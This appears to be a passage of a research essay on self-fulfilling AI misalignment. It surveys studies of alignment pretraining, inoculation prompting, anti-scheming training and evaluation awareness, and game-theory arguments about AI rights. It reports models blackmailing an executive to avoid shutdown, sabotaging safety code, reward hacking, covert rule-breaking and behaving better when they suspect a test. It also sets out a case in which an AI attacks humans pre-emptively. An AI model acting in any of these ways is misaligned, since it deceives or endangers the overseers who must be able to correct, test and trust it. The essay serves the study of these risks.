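- A third model learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems choose to misbehave. These made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth learned from ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

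The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from the people checking it.

They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar material about AI safety and generated the invented documents to match these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations the documents describe. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

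| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | Textbook questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered** | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| **Filtered** | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| **Misalignment text added** | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| **Alignment text added** | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models is the most relevant to Turner's worry because it concerns text that people actually wrote. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the researchers removed favourable and neutral discussion as well as negative, so the comparison can't show that the negative discussion caused the difference. After post-training, the gap between the models shrank to about 4 points on both sets.

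Adding misalignment text had a much weaker effect than one might expect from the hypothesis. The rise from 45% to 51% did not appear on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on this text made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

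That explanation is incomplete, because the effect of misalignment text depends on when in training it is added, for reasons nobody has explained. When the researchers added it only during midtraining, misaligned choices rose to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. When they added it only in a short extra stage at the very end, the rates were 74% and 68%. Both versions used about a tenth as much of this text as the model trained on it throughout. Post-training reduced their rates on the article questions to 45% and 46%, still about 10 points above the unfiltered model, so misalignment text can do lasting harm by this measure.

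Alignment text reduced misaligned choices at every stage of training. The model trained on it throughout made the fewest after post-training, at 13%, compared with 15% when the text came at the very end and 24% when it came only in midtraining. The text also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. Much of the text in stories is scenery and plot, and these stories were also less similar to the test questions.

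### What multiple-choice questions can show

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time and the model given misalignment text 51%, so both rates may reflect the lack of a firm expectation as much as a tendency to misbehave. Guessing can't explain rates of 9% or 74%.

The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture. They varied the wording of the questions and the order of the answers, which shows how much the results depend on phrasing, but not how much they would change if the same model were trained again. A difference of 6 points could therefore be due to chance in training, though a difference of 36 points almost certainly isn't.

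The questions measure which of two given options a model predicts an AI assistant will pick, and the wording often makes the deceitful option obvious. To misbehave in real work, a model would have to notice an opportunity and act on it over many steps. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for tests of that kind.

The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* was also simpler than a leading company's, and its effects may not last. An earlier summary of the paper reports that when the researchers trained the finished models further on harmless material, the models drifted back towards the rates of misaligned choices they had before post-training. A company that customises a model for its own business could therefore bring back some of the expectations that post-training had hidden.

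### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic has studied the question in models that people use. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies sometimes misbehaved when they faced an invented ethical dilemma. In one test, a model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from another part of post-training, such as training on difficult tasks. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in such stories.

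The researchers concluded that a gap in Claude's safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Almost all of that training at the time consisted of conversations without tools, whereas in the blackmail test Claude could read and send emails. Misbehaviour fell when the researchers improved the safety examples or the text that came before them. It kept falling during later reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If reinforcement learning had been the cause, it should have made the problem worse.

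In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model also misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI by a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Post-training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, leaving the model with worse expectations of AI in general. Kutasov and colleagues think those expectations most likely came from science fiction, but they didn't train a model without science fiction to check.

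They did try to change the expectations by adding text. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large, carefully made collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many just showed an AI handling an awkward conversation well.

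This looks inconsistent with the experiments by Tice and colleagues, in which fiction failed. But Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories described the character's reasons and inner life instead of giving an AI a minor part in someone else's plot. Kutasov and colleagues weren't sure which features of the stories mattered.

Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. About 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a similar opportunity to misbehave lowered the average rate across three tests from 22% to 15%. Replacing the answers with ones in which the assistant also reasoned about values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

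The researchers got the same result from a far smaller set of dialogues in which Claude gives advice. In each, a user who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight asks what to do. Claude never has to act, so the dialogues look quite unlike the tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

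The advice dialogues probably also teach something more general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

These results are good evidence that a developer can improve a model by describing and explaining good conduct, at least on the tests Anthropic uses. They are only indirect evidence about the effect of gloomy text, because descriptions of good conduct could improve a model even if gloomy text hadn't caused its misbehaviour.

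### Attempts to repeat the results

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the clearest failure to extend the earlier findings. Researchers at the company started with a model about the size of its o4-mini. Using documents that Tice and colleagues had published, they trained one copy on 230,000 about well-behaved AI and another on as many about misbehaving AI. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training, which could have masked the documents' effect.

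On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three behaved better than before. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents usually behaved as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did best. In tests where the copies used tools to carry out tasks and had opportunities to cheat or deceive, all three had about the same average score.

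OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may draw a model's attention to the difference between good and bad conduct, and so help it learn good conduct later. They also warn that the documents might only make a model better at recognising tests. Their documents contained about 340 million tokens, which may have been too few, and they didn't try adding them earlier in pretraining.

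Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training overrides this kind of text. They invented a job in which a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples didn't reveal which motive was right.

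When the two motives later conflicted, a model with 110 billion parameters that had learned about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter when asked. The reverse effect was weaker. In a model that had learned about maximising profit, a few examples favouring the charter cut profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

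The effect also depended on the type of training. In a smaller model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers trained it on examples of decisions, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without letting it reason first. Models allowed to reason sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

If these results apply outside the invented trading company, a modest amount of clear training in good behaviour could overcome any bad expectations a model picks up from gloomy text about AI. Hopeful text may offer little protection, though, because a few mistakes in post-training could undo its effect.

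Two other studies found that the effects were fragile. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a small model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model that learns to cheat from becoming worse in other ways. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find flaws. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour, although instructions given during training can change what a model learns from cheating.

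*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining text. In each comment, an assistant judges the preceding passage by a written set of values. The researchers compared models trained on these comments from the start of pretraining with models trained on them only near the end.

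For models with 3 billion parameters, the early comments reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 points compared with no comments, while the late ones made no improvement. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the early comments helped by only about 2 points. The method may work better with larger models and more training text, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gain on the dilemmas disappeared when the post-training examples didn't match the character in the comments.

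Minder and colleagues measured choices between two options, as Tice and colleagues did. Their study included no reinforcement learning, and they say they don't know whether the character would persist after such training. They also didn't test whether text about misbehaving AI does harm.

### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project publishes scenarios in which advanced AI escapes human control, and some readers told it that publishing them could cause the outcome it feared. It replied in 2025 with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Most of the evidence above appeared after that reply, so each objection can be checked against it.

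Its main argument is that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Its faults, such as flattery, usually come from what post-training rewarded. The AI Futures Project expected post-training to dominate even more as companies spent more of their computing power on it.

The results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues support this objection. But in the blackmail tests, pretraining seems to have mattered where post-training had left a gap. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post similarly suggested that a model falls back on characters from pretraining once it is far enough outside its later training. Developers can't train a model for every situation it will meet, so the objection is right about ordinary use but weaker about rare emergencies, where misbehaviour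 could do the most damage.

The AI Futures Project considered Hu and colleagues' experiment the clearest example of self-fulfilling misalignment, but doubted that the effect has much influence on real models. Hu and colleagues had added their documents in a separate stage, which gives text more influence than it would have in the middle of pretraining, and simple post-training then removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues also found that misalignment text had little effect when they spread it throughout training but a large effect when they added it late. In their experiment, though, the late text still had an effect after post-training, at least on multiple-choice questions. Developers should therefore be more careful about what goes into the last stages of pretraining than about the web text as a whole.

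Another objection was that any single scenario is a negligible share of the training data. Results from Tice and colleagues support this. They added about 5.5 billion tokens of misalignment text and got a rise of 6 points on one set of questions and none on the other. That is about 1.8 million essays of 3,000 tokens each. Even the late additions that had a large effect were equivalent to roughly 170,000 essays. The AI Futures Project mentioned a possible exception, text about a specific model that a later model might identify with. The documents Hu and colleagues used were of this kind, but nobody has compared them with equally gloomy documents that name no model.

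The AI Futures Project wrote that if the problem proved serious, developers should clean their training data instead of asking the world to stop discussing AI. Turner had already proposed ways to do this, such as filtering out text about AI misbehaviour or giving more weight to favourable portrayals. Filtering helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but adding alignment text helped much more. Doing both lowered misaligned choices on the article questions to 4% before post-training, compared with 9% for the added text alone. After post-training, filtering had no clear further benefit.

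Filtering may also backfire. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter argued that a model that has never encountered the idea of reward hacking may cheat less often at first, but is more likely to become generally misaligned once it discovers a way to cheat, because it can't put what it has done in context. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that misalignment text sometimes improved behaviour.

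The AI Futures Project added that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news in one respect, because it would imply that developers could make AI safer with stories about good AI. Anthropic's results give this some support. But in the other experiments, the benefit of hopeful text often shrank or vanished after reinforcement learning or a little contrary training, so developers can't rely on such text alone.

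The AI Futures Project said that if anyone switches on a superintelligent AI while hoping that odd details of its training text won't matter, they have already failed. That claim is about how much certainty developers should demand, so no experiment can test it. It is a good reason to look for more reliable ways to control a model's values, but not a reason to ignore the training text in the meantime.

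### Should researchers write less about misalignment?

Within about a week of Hu and colleagues' results, a post called *Consider keeping your threat models private* argued that publishing descriptions of how AI could cause harm might make AI more likely to cause it. The argument has some merit if the effect is large and developers do nothing about it. Turner acknowledged that public discussion would then have a downside.

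Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Turner's post, asked for a prominent statement that people had not been wrong to write about misalignment. He thought open discussion of how AI might go wrong was important, and that any remedy should apply to the AI and not to the discussion. Turner at first thought such a disclaimer too defensive, but then added one. In it, he wrote that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions and that self-censorship would make no real difference among trillions of other tokens.

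Another commenter, Martin Randall, considered when this kind of writing could have been a mistake. If ordinary human text almost never makes AI misaligned, the writing did no harm. If ordinary text can make AI misaligned, people need to know that, and they can't find out without discussing it. The writing was a mistake only if human text is safe apart from the part about misaligned AI. Even then, it was too late to keep the text free of such material after *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out.

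Randall's argument answers the claim that nobody should ever have raised the subject, but it doesn't settle whether another million pages would matter, since the harm could grow with the amount of text. That depends on the size of the effect, which looks small for text scattered through pretraining data.

Developers also need people to write about AI misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues drew their test questions from writing about AI safety, and their most effective documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it, which requires someone to have thought of that option first. A commenter called Raemon added that people may want to use moderately advanced AI to help make much more advanced AI safe, and it could hardly do that without knowing how AI can go wrong. Turner answered that the aim is to avoid teaching models that AI deceives, not to keep them ignorant of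 deception, and that developers could do this by changing how much of each kind of text they use.

Developers therefore have most of the responsibility, because they choose the training text and can measure its effects. An author who is still worried can post a request that programs collecting training text skip a web page, or limit how fast they can copy it. Neither method is foolproof, but both leave the page open to human readers.

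## Whether developers' suspicion of a model shapes its training

Developers may also suspect that a particular model they are training will cheat on its tasks or deceive its overseers. They can then change how the training describes this conduct, train the model not to do it, or change what the model stands to lose. Any of these could affect the model much more than a pessimistic essay in its pretraining text.

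### Telling a model that it may cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to reward hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They told a model about several ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and allowed those cheats.

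The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding harmful goals. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one kind of bad conduct to many. Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when using tools to carry out tasks.

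Changing one line in the training instructions reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%. The changed line presented cheating as acceptable, for example because it would help the researchers understand their tasks. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, trains the model with it, and removes it before people use the model. Two research teams had introduced the technique a month earlier. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Training on these answers normally teaches a model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often used capitals afterwards but answered in English.

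Tan and colleagues then trained models on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, one of them computer code with hidden security flaws. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example prevented almost all of the wider misbehaviour, but the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing flawed code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on cheating in code, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery and abusive replies. The technique reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five comparisons. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct"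 reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

A developer who suspects that a model will cheat might prefer to forbid cheating, which helps if it stops the cheating. But if the tasks still reward cheating, the model may learn to cheat anyway, and training then rewards it for breaking a rule. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a small model under six versions of the instructions, including one that told it not to cheat and one that called cheating misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six, but faster when the instructions encouraged cheating.

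Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with publicly available models. Their models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became more broadly misaligned. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and on two tests the models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour. But the researchers trained only one model per instruction, and later found signs that one of their training settings had weakened emergent misalignment.

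Other replications were more successful. In *Shallow Beliefs*, which used a larger model and five training runs per condition, inoculated models cheated but behaved about as well on other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with the added instruction, but almost never after the researchers removed it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites a study in which the technique gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

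### Why the description matters

One explanation is that a model infers its character from how training labels its acts. An employee who takes stationery home with the manager's permission has no reason to think of themselves as a thief. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission may learn only that cheating is allowed on this task, while one that cheats against instructions may become more like the dishonest characters in its pretraining text. This fits the persona account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which post-training selects and refines a character the model learned earlier.

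A simpler explanation is that the added instruction leaves the model with less to learn. In the simplest case, with two possible responses, training pushes the model towards an example's response with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that response. As an invented example, a model might write flawed code 5% of the time under ordinary instructions and 70% of the time when told to. The push is then proportional to 0.95 without the added instruction and 0.30 with it. A weaker push changes the model less, so less of the bad behaviour carries over to other situations.

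Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and it accounts for the correlations that Wichers and colleagues found. It can also be combined with the idea of a character. In the online discussion *Inoculation prompting*, a commenter who had worked on the project said the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training on those examples doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

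The instruction's meaning might matter even less than this. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed sentence in the training examples can tie a habit to that sentence, so the habit weakens when the sentence is removed. They repeated seven earlier experiments and found that irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed what the model had learned. When they trained with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt instead of one fixed wording, the protection against emergent misalignment often mostly disappeared. They concluded that this effect explains part of inoculation prompting's benefit in some cases, but couldn't say how much. They used fairly small models and one training run per result.

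A learned link between the instruction and the misbehaviour can't easily explain all of the benefit of inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention flawed code, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that such prompts worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers left the instruction in place during testing. If training had only tied the misbehaviour to the instruction, leaving it in should have brought all of the misbehaviour back.

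But other results are hard to explain if the model has simply learned that its cheating was innocent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models could still misbehave when given a sentence similar in form to the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. This happened less, but still happened, when the models had been trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

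The results in *Shallow Beliefs* are another difficulty for the character explanation, because endorsing a favourable description of cheating wasn't enough to protect the model. The model trained on documents containing such a description defended their view even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat with neither the documents nor inoculation. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and other bad conduct.

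Africa and Holmes tested whether the bad behaviour remains after inoculation. They replaced the English instruction with a specially trained token that users can't type, and removed it after training. When they gave the English instruction to conventionally inoculated models, between 12% and 32% of answers were misaligned, wherever the comparison was informative. For models inoculated with the token, the figure was at most 8%. They concluded that their method hides the harmful behaviour instead of deleting it. The method also failed to prevent flattery and harassment.

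The evidence therefore suggests that how developers describe an act during training can change how far its effects spread. This doesn't require the model to resent suspicion or have a view of itself. A developer who suspects cheating should first try to fix the tasks that reward it, which also prevented the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment. If that isn't possible, forbidding the cheating while still rewarding it may be worse than permitting it.

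However, giving a model permission to cheat is different from telling it "we expect you to cheat", which expresses the developer's opinion of the model. These experiments mostly varied whether the instructions allowed or requested the behaviour, so they don't show what happens when a model learns only that its developer distrusts it.

### Training a model not to scheme

A developer who suspects a model of scheming can also train it to behave openly. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's models a short set of principles against such actions and trained them to reason about these before acting.

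The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 situations. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although a few serious failures remained.

On these figures, acting on the suspicion made the models better, but a model that had learned to recognise tests would produce similar figures. After the training, the models' written reasoning more often mentioned being tested. When the researchers changed this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement.

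Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests (these numbers are invented). If it classifies 40% of situations as tests, its overall rate is (0.6 × 20%) + (0.4 × 1%) = 12.4%. If training only made it better at spotting tests, raising that 40% to 90%, the overall rate would fall to 2.9%, but the model would be just as dangerous in real use. In this example, better detection alone could never bring the rate below 1%, so a fall to 0.4% would require the model to act covertly less often in at least one kind of situation.

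Other experiments suggest that a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. In the blackmail test described in the previous section, Lynch, Wright and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 made the threat in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). This is only a correlation, since the model may have been more likely to call a scenario a test when the scenario was less convincing for other reasons.

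Golechha and colleagues looked for a causal effect by adding statements to the instructions of a model that had become misaligned. Telling it that it was being tested reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well. They weren't confident in this result because the differences were small and they had tried only two models. In the other model, which hadn't learned to cheat, the same kind of statement slightly increased misbehaviour.

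Developers can't measure this awareness well, so it is difficult to correct for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses two measures: how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and how well it can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Counting mentions alone could miss much of the awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied the internal activity of six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) and found a signal in each that distinguished test questions from real users' messages. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions showed no sign of this awareness.

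The signal doesn't prove that a model understands it is being tested, since test questions differ from ordinary messages in style and subject. It was also almost unrelated to whether a given response mentioned a test. But strengthening it made the models mention tests more often, so it seems to be more than a difference in style.

Heidari and colleagues also examined one family of models at several stages of training and found that the signal was already present after pretraining, before any training as an assistant. It became clearer during the first stage of post-training. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem simply by not training against scheming. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

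OpenAI has warned that trying to train out scheming could teach a model to scheme more carefully. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that training a model that had been given certain traits widened the gap between its watched and unwatched behaviour, even though the training never rewarded scheming. This result is a reason not to treat good behaviour during training as proof of good behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's training had this effect.

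Training against suspected scheming differs from most of the workplace and lending examples, in which suspicion provokes the defection. The clearest danger so far is that the training makes the model look safer than it is, so that acting on the prediction seems to have prevented the defection when it hasn't.

### Giving a model less reason to attack

Suspicion may also affect what an AI system has to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers future AI systems that can make and carry out long-term plans. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with human ones, and humans may want to shut them down or retrain them, which would prevent them from achieving their goals. Such a system therefore has a reason to disempower humans first, which gives humans a further reason to act against it.

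Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma by default, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They think giving AI systems a right not to be needlessly harmed would change little. Instead, they propose rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, similar to those of companies. Humans and AI systems could then benefit from trade for a long time, and a war would destroy those benefits.

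The table uses invented numbers to show how trade could change the game. Each figure is what one side gets.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither side attacks** | 1 | 3 |
| **This side attacks and the other doesn't** | 2 | 2 |
| **Both sides attack** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **The other side attacks and this one doesn't** | 0 | 0 |

Without trade, attacking brings 2 instead of 1 against a peaceful opponent and 0.5 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. Reassurance is useless because even a side that is certain of peace does better by attacking. With trade, mutual peace brings 3, which is more than a successful attack, so the only reason left to attack is fear that the other side will. If *q* is the probability that the other side stays peaceful, staying peaceful is worth 3*q* and attacking is worth 2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). Staying peaceful is at least as good if *q* is 1/3 or more.

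Trade therefore turns the dilemma into the two business partners' pre-emption game, where forecasts matter. If humans publicly expect an attack, the AI system could expect them to act first, which would lower its *q*. So rights alone wouldn't guarantee peace, and each side would still need some confidence in the other.

The most serious objection to the proposal concerns how much AI systems would gain from trade as they become more capable. If a successful attack were worth 2.8 to the AI system instead of 2, it would need a *q* of about 0.71 to stay peaceful. If the attack were worth more than 3, no amount of confidence would be enough. A system that could do all human work more cheaply might still gain from trade, but it might gain more by taking the resources humans use.

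Property could also help an AI system prepare an attack, so a developer who suspects a system of bad intentions would take a risk by granting it property rights. The system might not trust those rights either, since a government could withdraw them and a developer could retrain the system to want something else. The model also assumes that AI systems have lasting goals that shutdown would frustrate. It is unclear how far this is true of current language models, whose behaviour can change a lot with a few words of instruction.

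Anthropic has taken a much smaller step. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promises to keep the weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard process and more support for users attached to particular models.

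One of Anthropic's reasons was safety. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company wrote that it could address this partly through training and partly by making retirement less concerning to models. Its other reasons were users' attachment to older models, research on them, and the possibility that models have welfare that matters morally.

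Keeping the weights, like the insurance in the pre-emption game, reduces what the model loses if the developer does what the model fears. But a promise to keep them can affect a model's behaviour only if the model learns of the promise, from its training text or its instructions, and treats it as true. Developers make the promise harder to trust when they test models with invented threats and false emails, because a model that learns about these tests has less reason to rely on what it is told about its future.

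Anthropic's announcement did not compare models that knew about the commitments with models that didn't. The company could do so by repeating its shutdown tests and including an accurate description of the commitments in only some runs. Until someone does, the safety benefit is a reasonable guess. The commitments seem a small enough burden to justify on that basis, but property rights for AI systems would need much stronger evidence.

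### Whether language models react to distrust as people do

People react to suspicion because of guilt aversion, resentment of control and fear of attack. A language model might behave as if it had the same motives because it learned from human writing. It might instead reason about the payoffs and ignore what its partner thinks of it.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in games including the prisoner's dilemma. In single rounds without further information, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

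Six of the models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change complete by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. Each figure comes from only ten decisions, but the differences between the models are large.

In their written reasoning, the models focused mostly on their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which made cooperating evidence that the other would cooperate too. This doesn't look much like the reasoning of a person who feels trusted and wants to repay that trust. In games such as the stag hunt, where fear can prevent cooperation, the score made a difference mostly when it was low.

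A model's experience with its partner also affects whether it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each player could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a trust game, for example, one model cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80.

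When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so the amount of text wasn't the only cause of the decline. A longer history includes older defections, so one defection can lead to retaliation many rounds later. Cooperation often fell less when the models chose without writing out their reasoning first.

Liu and colleagues linked the decline mainly to a loss of forward-looking reasoning, although suspicious language also became more common as the history grew. They trained one of the affected models on examples, all from a single game, of reasoning about long-term benefits. With the longest history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across all four games. Such reasoning resembles the human motive of keeping one's word because the relationship has a future. Almost all the examples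 ended in cooperation, though, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate and not just to think ahead.

Neither experiment told a model that its partner expected it to defect. A similarity score concerns how the players make decisions, and a history of betrayal shows what a partner has done. No published experiment appears to have varied the partner's expectation while keeping everything else the same, so it is unknown whether language models show guilt aversion or trust responsiveness towards someone who distrusts them.

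Researchers could easily adapt the lost wallet game to test this. They could give many copies of a model the same trust game and randomly tell each copy that the truster puts the chance of repayment at 10%, that the truster puts it at 90%, or nothing. Unlike the students at Northwestern, a fresh copy wouldn't remember having made the choice before, so any change couldn't come from being asked twice. The researchers would have to use many wordings, because a single word can change a model's behaviour. They would also need a game in which the model usually cooperates, because a model that always defects can't defect more often when it learns that someone expects it to.

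## Choosing what to do with a forecast of defection

A manager, bank or developer with a worrying forecast usually has to respond before anyone has run the right experiment. The predictor should compare the expected loss from doing nothing with the expected loss from acting, using the defection rate that acting would produce to calculate the second.

Let *r*₀ be the risk of defection if the predictor does nothing and *L*₀ the loss if the agent then defects. Let *r*₁ and *L*₁ be the same quantities after the predictor acts, and *c* the cost of acting. Acting is right if

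*r*₁*L*₁ + *c* < *r*₀*L*₀.

Suppose an employee might leave for a competitor and take clients along. The employer could limit that employee's access to client files, which would offend the employee, or check everyone's downloads.

| Option | Risk of defection | Loss per defection | Cost of acting | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| **Limit this employee's access strictly** | 0.5 | 30 | 2 | 17 |
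| **Limit this employee's access loosely** | 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 27 |
| **Check everyone's downloads** | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 15 |

The strict limit is better than doing nothing even though it more than doubles the risk of defection, because a defection then does much less damage. The loose limit provokes the employee just as much but prevents too little damage to justify the added risk. Checking everyone is best, provided it leaves the risk at 0.2.

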